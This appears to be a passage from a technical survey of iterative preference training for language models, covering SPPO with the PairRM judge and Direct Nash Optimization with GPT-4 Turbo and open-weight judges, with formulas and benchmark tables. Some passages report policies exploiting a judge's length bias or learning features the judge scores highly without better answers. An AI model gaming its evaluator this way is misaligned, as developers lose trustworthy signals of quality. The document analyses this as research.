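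SPPO scores 2.1 points higher than Snorkel's model, but differences in tuning can produce a larger gap than that. The two runs of iterative DPO score 4.1 points apart even though they share a starting model, a judge and a source of prompts. SPPO also scores 6.2 points higher than Wu and colleagues' own DPO run, which is a fairer comparison because they tuned both methods in the same way. A 2026 variant, S-SPPO, has a reported LC win rate of 30.84%, which is 2.3 points above the original, but differences in tuning could also explain a gap of that size.

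PairRM can also improve a model's answers without any training. When the original Mistral model writes 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM picks one, the LC win rate rises from 17.11% to 22.45%. This is about 70% of the gain from the first round of SPPO. Three rounds of SPPO gain much more, and having PairRM choose among 16 answers from the final model adds another 3.6 points.

SPPO improved less on other tests. Its average MT-Bench grade fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59, compared with 7.58 for Snorkel's model. Its Arena-Hard score improved more, from 12.6% to 23.3%, compared with 20.7% for Snorkel's model. Its average over six academic tests rose from 65.74 to 66.75 in two rounds, then fell to 66.40.

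One of the academic tests, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems with known answers, so its scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The starting model solved 41.9% of the problems. After three rounds of training on pairs chosen by PairRM, SPPO solved 42.7%, Snorkel's model 36.8%, and the other iterative DPO model 32.3%. The DPO training that improved chat scores apparently also weakened the models' mathematics, while SPPO avoided that loss but gained little.

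PairRM ranks IPO's final, third-round model above SPPO's, although IPO's is more than eight points behind on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 Turbo judges. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long answers, which the IPO model had learned to exploit. This is an instance of over-optimising against a fixed judge.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with the same small judge. Its LC win rate rose from 22.92% to 31.73%, 35.15% and 38.77% over three iterations. It gained more than Mistral, so a judge with one-twentieth of the policy's parameters could still improve the stronger model.

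### How much supervision the judge brings with it

Developers of these systems make slightly different claims about outside help. Snorkel AI states that it used no responses from other language models. Xiong and colleagues say that they used none from the powerful closed models and that the external information was the preference signal. Both claims are accurate. Wu and colleagues go further and say SPPO achieved its results without external supervision, including preferences, from GPT-4 or other stronger models. Elsewhere in the paper, they make an exception for "a small-sized reward model".

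SPPO did not query GPT-4 during training, but PairRM had been trained partly on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. The policy also trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so PairRM had probably learned from GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers to many of the same prompts on which it later judged the policy. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the trained policy.

UltraRM also learned partly from GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues used it to label the data in their small-scale experiment, although they avoided ChatGPT conversations as training text because learning from them would look too much like distillation, the copying of a stronger model.

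A judge's size is a poor guide to how much supervision it contains. Among these systems, only PairRM is smaller than the policy it trains. UltraRM is larger, and the judge in *RLHF Workflow* is the same size. In that project, when prompted to judge, Llama 3 8B Instruct was right on 44.3% of RewardBench's harder chat comparisons and 71.3% of its safety questions. Training the same model as a reward model on the labels in the large collection of preference data raised its accuracy to 65.1% and 87.8%.

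The claim of independence is still partly true. The labels are a one-time expense, and the loop makes better use of them than offline DPO does, as multi-step RSO showed with its 77,000 old pairs. A frozen judge can also evaluate many policies, including ones created after it was trained. Developers can download PairRM and run it themselves without paying a model provider for each comparison.

INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization), a later method, also uses a judge trained beforehand, in this case an open-weight preference model. Its loss works on pairs, so it doesn't need SPPO's estimate of a win rate for each response. Measuring how much GPT-4 contributes to any of these results would require training a second judge without the machine-labelled data and running the same loop again. Several of PairRM's training sets contain human choices, so data for that experiment already exists.

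## GPT-4 as judge and teacher: Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) makes GPT-4 central to the training loop, whereas Snorkel AI and the developers of SPPO kept it out. In the paper's method, DNO, GPT-4 Turbo rates the policy's responses in every round. It also writes its own response to each prompt, the *gold response*, which is compared with the policy's. The paper includes a theory of where repeated rounds lead, but the algorithm used to produce its results follows that theory only loosely.

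### Preferences that run in a circle

PairRM can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, but a reward model can't, because it gives each response a single score. Human preferences can also form a cycle, especially when a dataset pools many people. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses and three groups of people. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs.

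Suppose the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population. B then beats A 66% of the time, A beats C 67% of the time, and C beats B 67% of the time. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. A reward model trained on these choices would still score A slightly above the others, because A wins 50.5% of its comparisons on average, C wins 50% and B wins 49.5%. A policy that maximised this reward with no KL penalty would always answer A, although 66% of people prefer B to A. If the first group were slightly larger than the other two, the policy would always answer B instead.

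GPT-4 Turbo's preferences are also sometimes circular, meaning that it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had it compare answers from three models at a time on the AlpacaEval prompts, showing each pair in both orders. Its preferences were circular on 4% of prompts when the best and worst models were far apart and the middle one clearly beat the worst, and on 8.5% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. A scalar reward cannot represent circular preferences, so with a judge as good as GPT-4 Turbo it misdescribes a small minority of cases.

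### A game the policy plays against itself

The alternative is to drop the score and work directly with a preference function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. Two policies each answer the same prompt, and the judge picks a winner. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for how often policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ across prompts and responses. The goal is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

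$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy is the Nash equilibrium of the game, and it wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the three-group example, it answers A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%. A small change in group sizes shifts these shares slightly, whereas it made the reward-maximising policy switch from one answer to another.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a true reward exists, the equilibrium is the policy that maximises it.

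The usual way to find such an equilibrium is to train two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that one is enough. If two identical policies play this game, each faces the same situation as the other, so they make the same updates and stay identical. The second copy is redundant, and the policy can compete against its own samples. The reward for a response becomes its expected win rate against them:

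$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

SPPO estimates the same quantity with PairRM. This quantity changes as the policy improves, unlike an ordinary reward, because a response that beats most of the first round's samples may lose to most of the third round's. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the approach without training, by working out how to mix several sampled responses to a prompt.

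### What the theory guarantees

Like SPPO, DNO would ideally reweight the current policy by the exponential of the win rate, here divided by $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. Call the resulting policy $\pi^*_{t+1}$. Rosset and colleagues approximate this update with a loss on pairs, so that the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the target $z$ comes from the difference between their win rates, and the prediction $\hat z$ comes from the policy's log-ratios:

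$$z = \sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DNO}} = -z \log \hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$$

If $z$ were 1, this would be the DPO loss. With the win rates of A and C from the SPPO example, 0.733 and 0.300, $z$ is about 0.607.

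As with SPPO, exact updates would bring the average of all the rounds' policies towards the Nash equilibrium, by Swamy and colleagues' proof. Each new policy would also beat the one before it. The exact update maximises the win rate against $\pi_t$, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$. The old policy scores exactly one half on this objective, because it ties with itself and has a divergence of zero. The best policy must score at least as much, so

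$$P(\pi^*_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t\big)$$

Real training only approximates the exact update, and the paper's main theorem limits the error. After training on $N$ pairs, the expected squared distance between the learned policy and the ideal one is at most on the order of

$$\frac{C_t\, R_{\max}^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of responses. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, $R_{\max}$ is the largest log-ratio allowed, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C_t$ is large when the training pairs miss the responses on which the learned and ideal policies disagree. Sampling from the current policy should help keep $C_t$ small, because one update rarely moves a policy far.

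The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal update and that the log-ratios stay bounded. Developers can measure the log-ratios during training, but they can't verify that a neural network can represent the ideal update. The theorem guarantees improvement only over the previous policy, as measured by the judge's preferences. It doesn't guarantee that benchmark scores will rise each round or that the policy will overtake GPT-4.

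### What the practical version drops

Rosset and colleagues ran iterative DPO with a special rule for choosing pairs. The exact win rate is impossible to compute because it averages over everything the policy might write, so they used GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of six responses instead.

The practical version also replaces the soft target $z$ with DPO's label of 1. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $z$ can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. To bring $z$ closer to 1, Rosset and colleagues multiply the rewards and $\beta$ by the same constant, which leaves the ideal update unchanged. For $z$ to reach 0.95, the constant must be about 7 if two win rates differ by 0.433, and about 29 if they differ by 0.1. With a larger constant, the policy needs more data to learn the update accurately, so DNO trains only on pairs with a clear gap in ratings.

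After the last round, Rosset and colleagues keep the single policy that does best on validation data, although their convergence proof covers the average of all the policies. Munos and colleagues proved that the last policy converges in a version of the game with a KL penalty. Rosset and colleagues describe a variant of DNO for that game but use the simpler algorithm in their experiments.

"Direct Nash Optimization" argues that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preference function. Tsai and colleagues, who later re-implemented the method, say that the theoretical guarantees don't apply to the practical version.

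With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Direct Nash Optimization also can't learn from circular preferences. GPT-4 Turbo scores each response, and the chosen response in a pair always has the higher score, so the pairs for any one prompt fit a simple ranking. A reward model could have produced the same pairs. The method keeps only one feature of a general preference function, which is that a response's score can depend on its competitors because GPT-4 Turbo sees all six responses at once.

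### One round of DNO

The starting policy was Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B that Microsoft had fine-tuned on its Orca-2 data. Rosset and colleagues split the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one for each round, and used GPT-4 Turbo's answer to each prompt as the gold response.

In each round, the policy writes five responses per prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then receives them together with the gold response in one query, and rates all six on a six-point scale with a short justification for each. The points add up:

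- one point for text that has the form of an answer
- a second for relevance
- a third for dealing with a substantial part of the question
- a fourth for answering nearly all of it, with few errors and little padding
- a fifth for being entirely correct and succinct
- a sixth for expert quality with no unnecessary words

A response can be the chosen one in a pair only if it scores 5 or 6 out of 6. The rejected response must score at least 2 points lower, or at least 1 point lower if the policy wrote the chosen response. Rosset and colleagues relaxed the margin for the policy because gold responses rarely scored below 5, so a policy response could almost never have beaten one by 2 points.

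As an example, suppose the gold response scores 5 and the policy's five responses, A to E, score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The rule produces ten pairs:

| Chosen response | Lead required | Rejected responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (5) | 2 | D (3), E (2) | 2 |
| A (6) | 1 | gold (5), B (5), C (4), D (3), E (2) | 5 |
| B (5) | 1 | C (4), D (3), E (2) | 3 |

B is the chosen response in three pairs and the rejected response in another. The policy beats GPT-4 Turbo in only one pair, which exists because of the relaxed margin. Requiring a margin of 2 for every pair would remove that pair and leave seven.

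Rosset and colleagues tested the value of a rating margin separately, with one pass of offline DPO on UltraFeedback. Training on all 63,000 pairs gave a raw win rate of 9.60% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while training on only the 42,000 pairs whose ratings differed by at least one point out of ten gave 11.60%.

The policy then trains on the pairs for at most one pass. To stop it from returning to old mistakes, Rosset and colleagues mix in up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before that, without rating them again. Based on the number of new pairs in each round, the third round could have included about 40,000 replayed pairs alongside 50,400 new ones.

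### Results after three rounds

Rosset and colleagues compared DNO with several other ways of training the same starting model on the same prompts. One of these, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), needs no judge. It applies the DPO loss to pairs in which the chosen response always comes from a dataset of good responses and the rejected response always comes from the policy itself. It also resets the reference model after each round, according to *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit for this kind of training.

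SPIN converges only when the policy's responses match the dataset's, and *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that this limits its performance. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's gold responses as the dataset.

Direct Nash Optimization also tests DNO-Restrictive, which collects GPT-4 Turbo's ratings but keeps only the pairs in which the gold response wins. In the example above, it would keep two pairs, whereas SPIN would create five, including one that prefers the gold response to A even though GPT-4 Turbo rated A higher.

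| Training | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76 | 6.99 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Supervised training on GPT-4 Turbo's responses | 11.62 | 7.96 | 1,420 | 6.92 |
| Offline DPO, four passes | 19.49 | 18.22 | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 16.18 | 16.13 | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive, three rounds | 21.61 | 19.21 | 1,795 | 7.46 |
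| DNO, three rounds | 22.59 | 24.97 | 2,228 | 7.48 |

DNO has the highest win rates, and its raw win rate also exceeds the 20.44% of a self-rewarding model with 70 billion parameters. Its LC win rate is 11.8 points higher than its starting model's, but that model had been through only one pass of supervised training. Three passes on the same Orca data raised the starting model's LC win rate to 15.90%, which is 6.7 points below DNO's.

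Training the policy to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised its length-controlled win rate by less than a point, while offline DPO raised it by almost nine. The policy therefore seems to learn more from comparisons between good and bad responses than from good responses alone.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that a policy must be able to learn from pairs in which it beats its teacher. They base this on raw win rates, in which DNO leads DNO-Restrictive by 5.8 points. On the length-controlled measure, the lead is only one point, and DNO's responses are 24% longer. In this experiment, the policy may mostly have learned to write longer responses from the pairs it won.

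Another of their experiments is better evidence for working in rounds. They shuffled all the pairs that DNO had produced over three rounds and trained the starting model on them in a single pass. The LC win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.58%, compared with 22.59% for training in rounds. The responses and GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were the same in both cases, so the difference didn't come from the judge. The policy apparently learned more from each batch when it had just written the responses itself. On MT-Bench, though, the single pass scored highest, at 7.70. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many questions.

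DNO also raised the average score on six academic tests from 65.2% to 67.5%, but accuracy fell on one of them, the school mathematics test GSM8K. It dropped from 63.5% to 57.2%, then 56.2%, then 54.2% over the three rounds. With SPIN, it fell to 44.8%. The policies trained with PairRM had shown a similar pattern, and a stronger judge didn't prevent it here.

### More prompts and more rounds

For their largest run, Rosset and colleagues gathered about 600,000 prompts from several public datasets, ten times as many as before, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer every one. They divided the prompts into six rounds of about 100,000 each.

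| Round | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.76 | 6.99 | 1,174 |
| 1 | 8.96 | 10.67 | 2,795 |
| 2 | 14.61 | 16.94 | 2,782 |
| 3 | 21.81 | 26.74 | 2,539 |
| 4 | 22.93 | 29.08 | 3,033 |
| 5 | 32.06 | 34.98 | 2,856 |
| 6 | 33.05 | 34.38 | 2,683 |

At the time, this was the best result for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's abstract describes it as a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is a raw win rate and the 33% is length-controlled. With length control applied to both, the gain is 22.3 points.

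After three rounds, this policy had seen about five times as many prompts as the smaller run's policy, but its LC win rate was slightly lower (21.81% against 22.59%). The extra gains came in later rounds. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the amount of data in each, though they didn't test this thoroughly. On MT-Bench, however, the final policy scored 6.97, barely above the starting model's 6.88.

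In the first round, the LC win rate fell while the average length more than doubled. The smaller run had the same problem. Responses sampled for its training pairs averaged 162 words at the start, 671 after one round, and 361 after two. In one example from Rosset and colleagues, the prompt asks when the Earth will run out of fresh water. The starting model answered in a paragraph. After one round, the policy added a summary, a conclusion, references, and four notes full of disclaimers.

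Rosset and colleagues call the jump in length wasted computation and say they wish they could control it better. The rating instructions asked GPT-4 Turbo to penalise wordiness, so either it didn't do so consistently or the DPO loss lengthened the responses regardless. Copying GPT-4 Turbo's style can't fully explain the jump, because in DNO-Restrictive GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen response, yet the policy's average response length rose only to 359 words.

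### Can the student surpass its teacher?

The paper claims that DNO can help a model improve even beyond a teacher as strong as GPT-4. The main evidence is the mix of new training pairs in the three-round run:

| Pairs for round | New pairs | Gold beats policy | Policy beats gold | Policy beats policy | Policy's average rating | Gold's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,800 | 50% | 7% | 43% | 3.46 | 4.99 |
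| 2 | 102,600 | 20% | 19% | 61% | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| 3 | 50,400 | 14% | 64% | 22% | 5.25 | 4.59 |

By the last round, the policy's responses had a higher average rating than GPT-4 Turbo's gold responses and beat them in almost two thirds of the new pairs. GPT-4 Turbo still rated every response, but its own responses had gone from being the chosen text in half of the first round's pairs to being mostly the rejected text by the third.

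The pair rule exaggerates the policy's lead over GPT-4 Turbo. If all five of the policy's responses score 6 and GPT-4 Turbo's gold response scores 5, the prompt yields five wins for the policy. If the scores are reversed, the prompt yields no wins for GPT-4 Turbo, because the gold response needs a lead of 2 to win.

Counting by prompt makes the policy look weaker. In the third round's data, the best of its five responses beat the gold response on 43.6% of prompts. Across all prompts, an average of 1.9 of the five beat it. Dividing 1.9 by 0.436 suggests that when at least one response won, more than four of the five did on average, so a minority of prompts produced most of the winning pairs.

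The average rating of the gold responses also fell, from 4.99 to 4.59, even though GPT-4 Turbo had written them all in advance. Rosset and colleagues don't know whether this is harmless. Tsai and colleagues saw the same fall with a different GPT-4 model, and point out two possible causes that can't be separated with the data. Each round uses different prompts, and the later ones may be harder. GPT-4 may also rate a response lower when better ones appear next to it.

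GPT-4 Turbo was rating its own work, which counts somewhat in the policy's favour. Language models tend to rate their own writing higher, so any such bias should have helped the gold responses. But the policy had already trained for two rounds on what this judge scores highly under these instructions, while GPT-4 Turbo had simply answered the prompts. The policy could therefore outscore it by learning which features the judge scores highly, including any that don't make an answer better.

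The results differ on AlpacaEval, even though GPT-4 Turbo is the judge there too. It is also the opponent, so a policy equal to its teacher would win half the time. The win rate was 24.97% for the three-round policy and 34.38% for the six-round policy. Both scored higher than an older version of GPT-4, but neither came close to matching GPT-4 Turbo.

Rosset and colleagues didn't separate the effect of GPT-4 Turbo's ratings from the effect of its gold responses. Doing so would take one run with its ratings but no gold responses, and another with the same gold responses but a different rater. Tsai and colleagues later removed the gold responses in one experiment and replaced the rater in another.

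## Direct Nash Optimization repeated with open-weight judges

Rosset and colleagues tested DNO with only one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, so their results couldn't show whether the method needs a judge of that kind. Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, found no public code for the method, so they rebuilt it from its published description. They applied it to two other models, first with GPT-4o as the judge and then with open-weight judges, which anyone can download and run. They published in 2026 but ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, and GPT-4o is no longer among the strongest judges.

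### Two policies and three judges

The policies were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. In the main runs, GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 Turbo in both writing the gold responses and rating all the candidates. In the second set of runs, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the Llama policy's responses, and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) rated the Mistral policy's.

Tsai and colleagues kept most of the procedure, including the three rounds and the replay of some earlier pairs, but slightly changed the rule for choosing pairs. They accepted a one-point lead only when a policy response beat the gold response, whereas Rosset and colleagues accepted it whenever the policy wrote the chosen response. With the ratings from the earlier example (5 for the gold response and 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 for the policy's), the new rule produces eight pairs instead of ten. Tsai and colleagues also reworded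 the rating instructions so that models outside the GPT family could follow them, and asked for scores without justifications.

The evaluation used the AlpacaEval prompts with two opponents, GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 (the June 2023 version of GPT-4). GPT-4o judged all the comparisons, including those with its own answers.

### What happened when the judge changed

The next table gives LC win rates against GPT-4o. Each row is a single training run.

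| Policy | Judge in training | Start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Average length, round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 31.71 | 39.01 | 41.57 | 45.32 | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.71 | 37.35 | 40.01 | 40.13 | 3,185 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 6.77 | 9.94 | 13.62 | 18.44 | 7,506 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large 2 | 6.77 | 16.40 | 14.29 | 16.30 | 7,699 |

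All four runs improved on their starting models. To compare the judges, Tsai and colleagues calculate how much of the gain survives without GPT-4o's ratings:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{final score with open-weight judge} - \text{starting score}}{\text{final score with GPT-4o as judge} - \text{starting score}}$$

For Llama, this is (40.13 − 31.71) / (45.32 − 31.71) = 8.42 / 13.61, or 62%. For Mistral, it is 9.53 / 11.67, or 82%.

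Against GPT-4-0613, the Llama policy's LC win rate rose from 49.64% to 70.18% with GPT-4o as the judge and to 58.91% with the open-weight judge, so it kept 45% of the gain. The Mistral policy started at 18.40% and reached 38.20% with GPT-4o and 38.71% with Mistral Large 2, which is effectively a tie. The same calculation also works for raw win rates:

| Measure | Llama: share kept | Mistral: share kept |
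|---|---|---|
| LC win rate against GPT-4o | 62% | 82% |
| Raw win rate against GPT-4o | 94% | 94% |
| LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 | 45% | 103% |
| Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 | 77% | 106% |

The Llama figure ranges from 45% to 94% depending on the measure. It is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. The 62% would have been 77% if the open-weight run had finished two points higher against GPT-4o, and 47% if it had finished two points lower.

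The Llama policy trained with the 70B judge was 1.7 points behind the other Llama run after one round and 1.6 points behind after two, when it had made 84% of the other run's gain. The gap widened in the third round, when the policy barely improved and the other run gained almost four points. The Mistral policy trained with Mistral Large 2 was 6.5 points ahead of the run with GPT-4o after the first round but did not improve after that.

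One explanation is that a policy needs a more discerning judge as its responses improve, because the remaining differences are harder to see. Another is that each further round with GPT-4o moved the policy closer to GPT-4o's preferences, which raised its evaluation scores. The results fit either explanation. The pattern also didn't hold in every comparison. Against GPT-4-0613, the Mistral run with GPT-4o as its judge did slightly worse in the third round.

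Mistral Large 2 also formatted its ratings less consistently than the other judges. Tsai and colleagues discarded any reply that their program couldn't read or that didn't score every response. They didn't count how many prompts they lost this way, so missing data, rather than poor judgment, could explain part of the flat trajectory.

### What the swap leaves uncertain

GPT-4o was the teacher, the training judge, one of the opponents and the evaluator. Replacing the training judge removes one of these roles but leaves GPT-4o as the evaluator. Some of the 5.2-point difference between the two Llama runs may come from GPT-4o giving better ratings during training, and some may come from the policy learning GPT-4o's preferences. The experiment can't separate these effects. Using GPT-4-0613 as the opponent doesn't solve this, because GPT-4o still decides which response wins. Later research on preference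 leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on the output of models related to it, supports this concern.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in the open-weight runs. If GPT-4o did, a proprietary model was still supplying text to the loop. If the open-weight judges wrote them, the runs changed both the teacher's answers and its ratings, and weaker answers could account for some of the lost gain.

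The open-weight judges were also much larger than the policies. Llama 3.1 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as the model it rated, and Mistral Large 2 has about 17 times as many as the model it rated. These runs support the claim that DNO doesn't require a proprietary judge, but no run used a judge of the policy's own size, so they don't show that DNO works without a stronger judge.

A policy can nevertheless outscore its judge on AlpacaEval. The Llama policy trained on the 70B model's ratings scored higher than the 70B model on three of the four measures. Its raw win rate against GPT-4o, for example, was 47.45%, compared with 39.94% for the 70B model. On the fourth measure, the LC win rate against GPT-4o, it was 1.3 points behind. But the two models were not compared directly, and such results are not unusual on this benchmark. Tsai and colleagues cite a Llama 3 8B model, trained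 with a different preference-learning method, that reached 44.7% on the public leaderboard when Llama 3 70B Instruct had 34.4%.

Other researchers have also had good results with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as a judge. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared it with a specialised 27-billion-parameter reward model. They had both judges score the same responses, then used each set of scores to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with ordinary DPO. The reward model was more accurate on RewardBench, at 94.3% against 84.0%, but the policy trained on the 70B model's scores did better on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. A judge's accuracy on a standard test is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a policy trained on its scores will perform.

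He et al. also found that this judge gave more useful scores when it saw one response at a time. Policies trained on those scores averaged 43.45 across five benchmarks, compared with 41.47 when the judge saw two responses together. They suspect that the longer input overloads the judge. DNO shows the judge six responses at once, which may have put the open-weight judges at a disadvantage, although neither group compared showing six responses at once with showing one at a time.

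### The teacher's answers and its ratings

GPT-4o provided the policy with both example answers and ratings, and Tsai and colleagues tested versions of DNO that removed one or the other. These versions all used the Llama policy with GPT-4o as the judge, in a separate configuration where the full procedure reached an LC win rate of 43.90% instead of 45.32%.

| What the policy learned from | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Change from full procedure | Raw win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Average length (characters) |
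|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no DNO | 31.71 | – | 35.51 | 2,237 |
| Gold responses, always preferred to the policy's | 35.17 | −8.73 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Ratings of the policy's own responses, no gold responses | 36.97 | −6.93 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| Gold responses and ratings, but only pairs the gold response won | 37.98 | −5.92 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
| Gold responses and ratings, full procedure | 43.90 | – | 41.77 | 5,324 |

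GPT-4o's answers alone raised the LC score by 3.5 points and its ratings alone by 5.3, while the two together raised it by 12.2, more than the sum of the separate gains. The change in the policy's responses over the rounds may explain this. In the first round, GPT-4o rated them 3.28 out of 6 on average, against 4.86 for its own gold responses, so the policy had much to learn from the answers. By the third round, the policy's average was 0.26 points above GPT-4o's. Always preferring the gold response would by then mislabel many pairs, and the ratings prevent that.

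Comparisons among the policy's own responses seem to add little once the gold response is available. With one policy response per prompt instead of five, the only possible pairs are between that response and the gold one, and the policy still reached 44.90%. It reached 45.96% with three samples and 44.15% with seven. The one-sample run used 6,733 pairs, about a tenth as many as the full procedure.

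Without correction for length, the win rates for answers alone, ratings alone and both together all finished between 40.9% and 42.0%. That spread is smaller than the standard error of a single evaluation, which is up to 1.9 points. So the evidence that the policy needs both depends entirely on the correction for length.

That length correction also had the opposite of its usual effect here. It raised the score of the full procedure, whose answers averaged 5,324 characters, by 2.1 points, and lowered the score of the run without gold responses, whose answers were half as long, by 3.9. One possible cause is that AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length from each model's own answers. If a model's longest answers tend to lose, perhaps because they ramble or hit the length limit, the correction can count length as a disadvantage and raise the model's score. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that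 they haven't validated the correction for answers this long.

### Imitation under another name

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from always preferring the gold response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which policy minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

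$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the best policy is $\pi_w$, the source of the chosen responses. If the teacher always supplies those, DPO trains the student to imitate the teacher. Tsai and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the exponent 10, so the best policy would exaggerate the difference between teacher and student. It would multiply the reference weight of a response by 1,024 if that response were twice as likely under $\pi_w$ as under $\pi_l$. One pass of training probably stops well short of that policy.

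Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones often matters little. This may help explain why removing the gold responses hurt. However, DNO still requires a chosen response to score at least 5 without them, so prompts on which the policy never reaches that score produce no pairs.

If a stronger model's answers are so useful, a developer might train on them directly and skip the ratings. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this on several pretrained models. The usual recipe at the time was supervised training on GPT-3.5's answers, followed by DPO on GPT-4's preferences. The DPO stage typically added more than ten points to the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval, but supervised training on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat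 the whole recipe. Much of the apparent benefit of GPT-4's feedback had come from starting with a weaker model's answers. DPO also worked better when one response in each pair came from the teacher, which agrees with the LC results for gold responses in DNO.

Rosset and colleagues had found almost the opposite, since imitating GPT-4 Turbo raised their policy's LC win rate by less than a point. Their policy had already been trained on a large set of model-written answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues started from pretrained models without instruction tuning. The Llama policy in the DNO replication was also instruction-tuned, so imitation might have helped it little, but Tsai and colleagues didn't test this by training it on GPT-4o's answers. Their supervised baseline used the top-rated responses in UltraFeedback, many of which came from weaker 2023 models. It reached 33.73% after three passes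 and fell to 24.01% after ten.

### How far the scores vary for other reasons

Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. Some of their other results suggest the variation could be large. They tested minimum rating leads from one to five points with a separate training program that stopped each round after 2,000 steps, and the LC win rates stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%. The run with a two-point lead scored 37.72%, compared with 43.90% for the full procedure with the same lead in the other program. This 6.2-point gap must come from differences between the programs or from chance, and it is almost as large as the drop when the policy was trained without gold responses.

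Tuning also mattered. The researchers tried two learning rates, which produced win rates against GPT-4-0613 that differed by 5 to 10 points. They did little tuning of their own versions of SPPO and online DPO, which scored below the untrained Llama model, and they draw no conclusions about either method from those runs.

They also found that replaying old pairs mattered more than the gold responses did. Without replay, the LC win rate was 9.9 points lower than in a run from the same starting point, and the raw win rate was 3.5 points lower. The policy may have returned to its old mistakes, which replay is meant to prevent, but they didn't examine its responses to check.

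The ranking of the three ways to choose training pairs has somewhat better support than the size of any one gap between them. Always preferring the teacher's response did worst, keeping only the pairs the teacher won did better, and allowing the policy's responses to win did best. Rosset and colleagues found the same order on the LC measure with a different policy and a different GPT-4 model as the judge.

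## The model as its own judge: Self-Rewarding Language Models

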